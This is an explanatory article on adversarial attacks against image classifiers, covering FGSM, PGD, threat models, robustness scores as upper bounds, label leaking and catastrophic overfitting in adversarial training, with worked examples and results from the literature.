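# FGSM, PGD and TextFooler as tests of classifier robustness, and their limits

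## What is an adversarial attack, and what does a robustness score measure?

An adversarial attack on a classifier takes an input that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a small change, within set limits, that makes the label wrong. The correct answer is meant to stay the same. If the classifier mislabels the changed input, that input is called an adversarial example. Researchers run an attack on every item of a test set and report the share that the model still gets right as a measure of its robustness. Three attacks widely used for this are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes all the pixels of an image in a single step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which does so in many small steps; and TextFooler, which replaces words in a text.

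### Loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a neural network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel as a list of numbers, runs them through layers of arithmetic and produces ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest probability. The arithmetic depends on the network's parameters, which may number in the millions. Training adjusts these parameters until the network classifies most of the known examples correctly.

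Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss and written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the input and y for its correct label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, its loss on that image is about 0.1. The loss rises to about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

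The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when one quantity increases slightly and the others stay fixed. During training, those quantities are the parameters, and the training algorithm shifts each of them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack on an image instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. For an image of 784 pixels, the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has 784 entries, and a large positive entry marks a pixel where slightly more brightness makes the correct label less probable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

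### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The discovery was partly an accident. Biggio and Roli (2017) report in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's history, that the team was trying to interpret what deep networks learn by looking for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected to see the object or its background change, but the changes were almost invisible.

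For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the team wanted the shortest perturbation δ for which the network would assign x + δ to l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. An exact solution is generally out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum:

c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l)

The loss here is computed for the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the network towards l, while the first term keeps the change small. The team ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that refines its solution over many gradient computations, with different values of the weight c to find one that gave a successful perturbation. The procedure worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, switched from the correct label to "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less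 than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

It was also slow, because each image needed a series of optimisations. Goodfellow and colleagues say this is why training networks on adversarial examples was impractical at first.

Security researchers had encountered this weakness earlier. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get an email past a linear classifier and leave the message readable. Security researchers began using gradients in 2013, the same year as the ostrich images, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues used them to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017).

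### Why random noise is not enough

Adding random noise to images takes less computation than searching for adversarial perturbations, but it can miss most of the errors that a search finds. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that misclassified 2% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rate to only 2.2%. Perturbations of nearly the same average size, found by searching for changes that would make that network err, raised it to 100%. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable to a person, about half were still classified correctly.

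Random changes raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, and over hundreds of pixels the effects largely cancel. A search guided by the gradient can change every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The changes it finds are so rare among all possible small changes that random sampling is unlikely to hit one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Such a system is nearly as good as one that never fails if the disturbances are random, but it may be useless against someone who is looking for the failure.

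### The threat model and the budget

A search for the worst case needs limits, because an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog will always succeed. The threat model sets these limits by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

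An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

Attacks are either white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, and TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies on the model's output probabilities. Testers of image classifiers mostly assume white-box access, although few real attackers have a copy of the model. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker under the same limits, but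 the reverse is not true.

The last part of the threat model, what the attacker may change, usually takes the form of a budget, ε. For images the most common measure of a perturbation is the L-infinity norm, its largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The cap applies to each value separately and does not limit how many values can change. With a cap of 0.1, an attacker may shift every pixel in the image by up to 0.1 in either direction.

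Two datasets and two budgets recur throughout this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of single digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and its usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People can often still read the digits after an attack of this size, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and the attacker can at most raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Photographs depend on finer gradations, and Carlini and colleagues observe that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

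Both figures depend on the requirement that no permitted change alters the correct label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopts 8/255 for CIFAR-10 as one of the established thresholds at which the true label should stay the same for every permitted change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD a standard test, gives an example of a budget that violates this requirement. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. But every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these identical images the same label, which is right only a tenth of the time if there are ten equally common classes.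 The 70% therefore could not have been the model's accuracy against the worst permitted change. The attack used, FGSM, had failed to find this perturbation, even though it can be constructed without looking at the model.

In an attack on text, the perturbation is a list of replaced words instead of a change to pixel values. Automatic checks called constraints, such as a minimum similarity score between the old and new wording, limit the perturbation as ε does for images. These limits make tests comparable for both images and text, but real attackers may not stay within them.

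### Two ways of reporting a result

With the threat model fixed, the tester runs the attack and reports one of two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack; work on text also calls it after-attack accuracy. Attack success rate, as Jung and Szyller (2026) define it in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, is the share of *initially correct* inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The denominators differ, so the two figures do not simply add up to 100%. The relation is

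robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

where clean accuracy is accuracy without any attack. Only for a model with perfect clean accuracy is one figure the complement of the other, as *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, notes.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank two models differently. Suppose one model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and 60% under attack, and another classifies 60% and 48%. The attack success rate is 33% on the first and 20% on the second, so the second looks more robust by that measure, even though it classifies fewer images correctly under attack.

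### Why the score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy, the quantity of interest, is stricter than either figure. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation individually is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to 17 settings within a budget of 8/255, so the number of permitted images can have more than 3,700 digits. There is also no known shortcut that works in general. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

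An attack examines only a tiny part of this space, and its two possible outcomes differ in weight. If it finds an adversarial example, the matter is settled for that input, because anyone can feed the example to the model and watch it fail. If it finds none, then either none exists or the attack was too weak to find it, and the failed attempt does not tell these apart. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on software for such tests, draws the consequence that attacks can only ever bound a model's error rate from below. In terms of accuracy the bound is from above: true robust accuracy is at most the figure that the attack leaves standing, and may be far less. (Certified methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound.)

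Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images. Attack A finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90. Attack B finds them for only 10, but A failed on all 10.

| Test | Images broken | Still correct (of 100) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 90 | – |
| A alone | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| B alone | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| A and B together | 40 | 50 | 44% |

After attack A, the tester knows that true robust accuracy is at most 60%. Attack B appears much weaker, but running it as well lowers the bound to 50% because it succeeds on some inputs where A failed. True robust accuracy could still be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and a third attack could lower the upper bound further but not raise it.

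The gain from B appears only if the tester counts an image as an error when either attack succeeds on it. Many papers used to list the accuracy under each attack separately and take the lowest, which here would give 60%. Goodfellow gives an extreme example of how misleading this can be, with as many attacks as images and each attack fooling the classifier on a different image. Each attack alone causes a tiny error rate, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image fools the classifier on all of them.

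A robustness score is therefore subject to a different kind of error from an ordinary accuracy score. Accuracy on a random sample of test images may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a weak attack always overstates a model's robustness. Only a better attack, not more test images, reduces this error, which can be very large. When they applied stronger attacks to published defences, one defence's score fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10, and another's fell from 75% to zero on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

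A failed attack is some evidence that an image is safe. The evidence is stronger when many strong and dissimilar attacks, including some designed for the model being tested, all fail on the same image. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that stronger attacks cause more misclassifications and so tighten the bound on robustness. The value of a reported score therefore depends on the effort put into the attack, which the percentage alone does not show.

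Robust accuracy describes a whole test set and does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand an attack on any particular input. A score of 90% already allows for failures on a tenth of the test set, so, as Jung and Szyller observe, refuting it takes a stronger attack that lowers the score across the whole set, not just one adversarial example. The average also hides how easily the weakest cases fail. To expose such cases, Jung and Szyller switched the labels of selected CIFAR-10 training images, trained a model on the altered set with a standard defence, and then used PGD to push those images back to their original labels. This worked for 91% of the switched images that the model had learned, while the ordinary attack success rate on the same model was 37%. The standard score had given little sign of these weak points, although the 91% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs because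 Jung and Szyller created the weak points themselves.

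## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and why is it a weak test?

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel up or down by the full budget ε, in whichever direction the gradient indicates will raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a faster alternative to the L-BFGS search. It takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

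### Deriving the attack

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than ε. FGSM makes the problem solvable by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original image. With g standing for the gradient ∇ₓL at x, and n for the number of pixel values,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

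The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum, which is the dot product of g and δ. Because the cap applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, the product gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and the whole solution is

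δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. The adversarial image is x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), after clipping any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.

For a three-pixel image with loss gradient (0.2, −0.01, 0.5) and a budget of 0.03, FGSM adds the perturbation (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03). The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.021. The second pixel changes by as much as the third, although its gradient is fifty times smaller in magnitude.

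For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, this solution is exact. The model computes a score s = w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b. With the label y written as +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). This loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through the score and rises whenever ys falls, so the perturbation that lowers ys the most also raises the loss the most. Since the score is linear in the pixels, that perturbation is exactly δ = −yε·sign(w), by the argument above.

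Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. In this special case, no permitted perturbation does more damage than FGSM's, so the remaining 1% is the true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. A sign perturbation aimed at lowering the score makes every input push the same way, so the total change is

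3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.8

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.09

The two figures differ by a factor of √n, here about 55. The sum of contributions with the same sign grows in proportion to n. When contributions are independent and random, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with √n. On an image with a score of 2, the model gives the correct class a probability of 88%. For the same size of change to each pixel, random signs would typically move that probability by about one percentage point, whereas the sign perturbation lowers it to about 6%.

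If an input has n pixels and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the sign perturbation changes the score by εmn, while its L-infinity norm stays at ε regardless of n. In high-dimensional inputs, individually negligible changes can therefore add up to a large effect.

The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy images gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. The two networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples, close to the 89.4% of a network trained without noise.

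### The first results and the linearity hypothesis

That 89.4% error rate came from a maxout network, a strong design of the time, on MNIST at ε = 0.25. The network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%. A simple softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to ten classes) had an error rate of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but the images had been preprocessed to a different scale, so this budget can't be compared directly with today's 8/255.

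FGSM's speed also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used a training loss that gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM counterpart, which they regenerated as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on clean digits improved slightly. But the 17.9% was measured with the same attack the network had trained on, and later work showed that such a figure can be a poor measure of robustness.

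Based on the attack's success, Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train, but in a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, small changes can add up as described above. As evidence, they traced a network's outputs while increasing ε along the FGSM direction. The outputs followed a few straight segments, and the wrong answers filled long continuous stretches instead of isolated pockets.

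Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space is divided into many regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each one. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point at which a line between two images passes from one region to the next. If the assumption held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. Instead, the line between them crossed many regions, and in ordinary networks the FGSM direction typically crossed more than a random direction (the median ratio was 1.36 in one set of tests).

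Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, because crossing many regions would not matter if their slopes were similar. Using the original gradient to estimate the others gave an average error of over 250%. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

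This refutes the strict hypothesis, at least for the networks examined, but FGSM can still succeed because it uses only the signs of the gradient. Its estimate of the slopes can be poor as long as the loss is high enough where the step ends. Linearity alone also doesn't make a classifier easy to attack. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so a linear function with gentle slopes is hard to attack.

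A proof also supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that in fully connected networks with random weights, a single small step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with a probability that approaches one as the number of inputs grows. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction. However, it covers networks before training and measures perturbations by their Euclidean length, so it does not show what happens in the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

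### What a single step misses

FGSM measures the slopes at the original image and then takes the largest step the budget allows. If the slopes change along the way, a smaller step can raise the loss more. For example, if changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 50δ² and the budget is 0.03, the initial slope is positive, so FGSM adds the full 0.03 and the loss falls by 0.015. A change of 0.01 would have raised the loss by 0.005, but FGSM never tries intermediate values. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) identifies this fixed step size as the reason the attack explores the permitted region so poorly. Running FGSM again doesn't help because it returns the same image each time.

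In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared FGSM with an iterative attack on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photographs in ImageNet. FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 brightness levels. The iterative attack, which took many small steps towards the class the network considered least likely, fooled it on more than 99% of images.

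Their figures also cannot all be true robust accuracies. An ordinary network attacked with a single step towards the least likely class had an accuracy of 27.2% at a budget of 8 levels and 29.5% at 16. The larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. At 16 levels, the one-step attack must have missed adversarial examples that it found at 8.

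FGSM does better when the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues observe that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the network they trained to resist PGD kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The gap is much larger for networks trained on one-step attacks.

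### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. The network then classified test images more accurately after an FGSM attack than before it. It classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly, and 88.7% of the same images after FGSM changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses the term label leaking for an effect in which a network trained on enough FGSM examples can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation. This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, then turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern of changes. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies the corresponding example when the attack did not. The effect disappeared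 with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied, and with one-step attacks that did not use the true label.

The original MNIST experiment had the same flaw on a smaller scale. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained network from 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack still caused many more errors than that.

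*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this explanation, because it reports the same rise in accuracy even when the attack did not use the true labels. In the networks it examined, a step in the FGSM direction lowered the loss over a range of small budgets, as in the one-pixel example above, where the loss curves downwards just beyond the original image. Training on one-step examples can therefore produce the effect by reshaping the loss around each image, without the perturbation encoding the label.

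Whichever mechanism dominates, the resulting score doesn't measure robustness. Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating models with FGSM or any other method that uses the true label, and suggested using the model's predicted label instead. This removes the leak, but a single-step attack is still weak. They trained another network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, which also avoids the leak, and it was 74.5% accurate against that attack at 8 levels. Against the iterative version, it was only 3.0% accurate, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

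Mądry and colleagues also found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training remained attractive because it requires only one extra gradient computation for each update of the network, while training against PGD with seven steps requires about seven. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training can work if the FGSM step starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong version of PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

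| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
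| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues call the failure in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust network drops to zero accuracy under PGD but still does well against FGSM. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, since the two networks that collapsed have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table.

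They suspect the cause is a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by +ε or −ε, or leaves it alone where the gradient is zero. A step of 16/255 from a random start has almost the same result, because it is large enough to push every value to the edge of the budget. The network can then become robust at those values but not in between. They ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that its perturbations lay further inside the budget than those it found on a robust network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same failure as gradient masking, in which the network learns to defeat FGSM by making its gradient useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

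A short PGD attack on a single batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse, which FGSM itself cannot detect. Stopping training when the collapse is detected preserves some of the robustness, as the second row shows.

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. That claim holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but Wong and colleagues' own faster version of PGD training did better, using about five times as much computation as their FGSM training. The robustness from FGSM training was still real. On small MNIST networks, they could calculate the exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, and it was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. A weak attack can therefore be good enough for *training* a robust network even though it is unfit for testing one.

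Researchers have since proposed many ways of preventing the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast training methods using the same network designs, training schedule and data. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods kept about 50% accuracy, against 50.5% for PGD training with weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training. Training with the single-step methods took 43 to 49 minutes instead of 117. These methods include FGSM-PGI, which starts each step from perturbations stored earlier in training, and LIET, which removes label information during training.

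Plain FGSM training reached 37.3%, rather than the zero in the table above, at least partly because Pan and Yao selected the version of the network that did best against a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images. They did this for every method, and it works much like early stopping.

Some of the newer methods are still unstable. ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Pan and Yao interpret such a spread as a sign that a method is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Researchers are still studying what causes this overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, in which a trigger pattern determines the answer rather than the image's informative features.

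### Why testers still use it

FGSM is still used despite these weaknesses, because it takes little compute and a model that fails it is certainly not robust. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) used a close relative of FGSM to make a network for detecting targets in CT scans give wrong answers after changes too small to see.

A good score against FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the model was trained on the same attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) uses FGSM as the main gradient-based test in an audit of models that predict medical outcomes, noting that it takes little computation. Some of the models had been trained on FGSM examples as a defense, and they resisted FGSM better than the undefended ones. Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting can both produce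 that result without any gain in robustness. The audit also includes an attack that uses only the model's answers and no gradients, which gives some protection against this error. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) runs FGSM as a baseline alongside PGD, the more usual precaution for image classifiers.

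## How does projected gradient descent work, and why did it become the standard test for image classifiers?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones. After each step, it moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value, then computes a new gradient at the resulting image. PGD can therefore change direction where FGSM would overshoot.

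### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced an early version, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by one brightness level per step, clipping the result to the budget after each step. For a budget of ε levels, the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a budget of 8 levels takes ten steps. That is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. On the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, the method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48 levels. Above that it stopped improving, while FGSM continued to lower accuracy, largely because changes of that size make the pictures unrecognisable even to people.

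Taking many steps does not by itself make an attack strong. In their other paper of that year, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network at a budget of 8 levels. The network's accuracy was 26.4% under the basic iterative method but 1.8% under the version aimed at the least likely class, although both used the same step size and number of steps. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy on clean images and did not make the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

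Mądry and colleagues took up the method in 2017. They ran the attack several times, each from a different random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They also identified it as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. The word "descent" is slightly confusing because the attack raises the loss, which is the same as lowering its negative.

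### The algorithm, line by line

The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For an image x with correct label y, the attack runs as follows.

1. For each pixel value, draw a random number between −ε and +ε and add it to x. Clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. This is the starting image, x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y).
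3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss: z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)).
4. Clip each value of z to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1. This gives the next image, xᵗ⁺¹.
5. If the model misclassifies xᵗ⁺¹, keep it as an adversarial example and stop. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the steps run out.
6. Go back to line 1 and draw a new starting image, until the restarts run out.

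Lines 2 to 4 make up the update rule

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π stands for the projection, the clipping in line 4. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50 in the original image and the budget is 0.03. Its permitted range is 0.47 to 0.53, so if a step takes it to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53. A pixel that begins at 0.99 can only move between 0.96 and 1.00, because no value may exceed 1.

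Projecting a point means finding the nearest permitted point. This can be hard in general, but it is easy with an L-infinity budget because each pixel value has its own separate limits. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel value, so clipping each value to its limits minimizes each term and gives the nearest permitted image.

Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps because they make the step size easier to set. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by α, whatever the gradient's size, so the tester can work out how far the attack can move the image. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel needs 60 of these steps to cross its permitted range, so 40 steps cannot reach every permitted image from every starting point, though 100 can.

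Each step requires one gradient computation, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs up to 2,000 per image, compared with one for FGSM.

### A case in which FGSM fails

Take an image with a single pixel that the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1. Let the loss, measured relative to its value on the original image, be

L(δ) = δ − 1.5δ²

and let the model misclassify the image whenever L exceeds 0.1. The slope is 1 − 3δ. The loss peaks at δ = 1/3, where L is about 0.167, and the model is wrong for any δ between roughly 0.12 and 0.54.

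FGSM overshoots here too, jumping to δ = 1, where L = −0.5.

PGD with a step size of 0.25, started from δ = 0 for comparison, first moves to δ = 0.25. The loss there is about 0.156, so the attack has succeeded. The slope is still positive, so if the attack continues, it moves to 0.50, where the loss is 0.125 and the slope is negative. It then returns to 0.25 and alternates between these two points indefinitely. It never reaches the peak between them because every step has the same length.

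Other step sizes give quite different results on the same loss.

| Step size α | Values of δ visited after the start | Highest loss found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 … 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 … | 0.166 | succeeds from the third step |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 … | 0.156 | succeeds at every step |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 … | 0.125 | succeeds at odd-numbered steps only |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0.75 … | 0 | never succeeds |

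With a step of 0.05, an attack limited to two steps would stop too early. With a step of 0.50, a ten-step attack finds an adversarial example five times but finishes on the original image, so a tester who looks only at the last image would record the model as robust. The check in line 5 prevents this error. Durgule (2026) observes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that standard practice considers only the final image. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) give a version of the algorithm that keeps the best image found at any step of any restart.

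Step size matters for real networks too. Many testers use signed steps of a fixed size, around a tenth of the budget. Gowal and colleagues found that other settings worked better for every dataset and network they tested over a year. Croce and Hein (2020) add in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength.

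Restarts make little difference in the example above, since its loss has only one peak. Gowal and colleagues describe a one-pixel example whose loss has two peaks. A model with three classes labels the image correctly. Raising the pixel's value brings the model closer to choosing one wrong class, but not close enough within the budget. Lowering it can make the model choose the other wrong class. A run succeeds only if it starts in the lower half of the permitted range, because a run that starts in the upper half climbs to the upper edge and fails. An attack with one random start therefore succeeds 50% of the time, with two starts 75% and with ten 99.9%. Without random starts, every run would be identical.

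### The min-max formulation

Mądry and colleagues presented attack and training as two halves of one problem. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images as small as possible. They replaced the clean image with the worst image the attacker could make from it:

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which keeps the parameters fixed, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Earlier methods also fit this form. FGSM solves the inner problem after replacing the loss with a linear approximation, and PGD solves it approximately without that simplification.

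The formulation defines the goal independently of any particular attack. A classifier can get an image wrong only if it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, so its cross-entropy loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averaged 0.07 over all images, at most about a tenth of them could be misclassified under any permitted perturbation. This would hold for every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum loss, and PGD can only give a lower bound on it.

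The choice of loss weakens the link further. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that adversarial training in which the attacker's gain is exactly the trainer's loss has not produced enough robustness. Cevher, a member of the team, explains part of the reason in the slides for a talk of the same name. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it in training also limits errors, but an attacker who raises it does not necessarily cause one.

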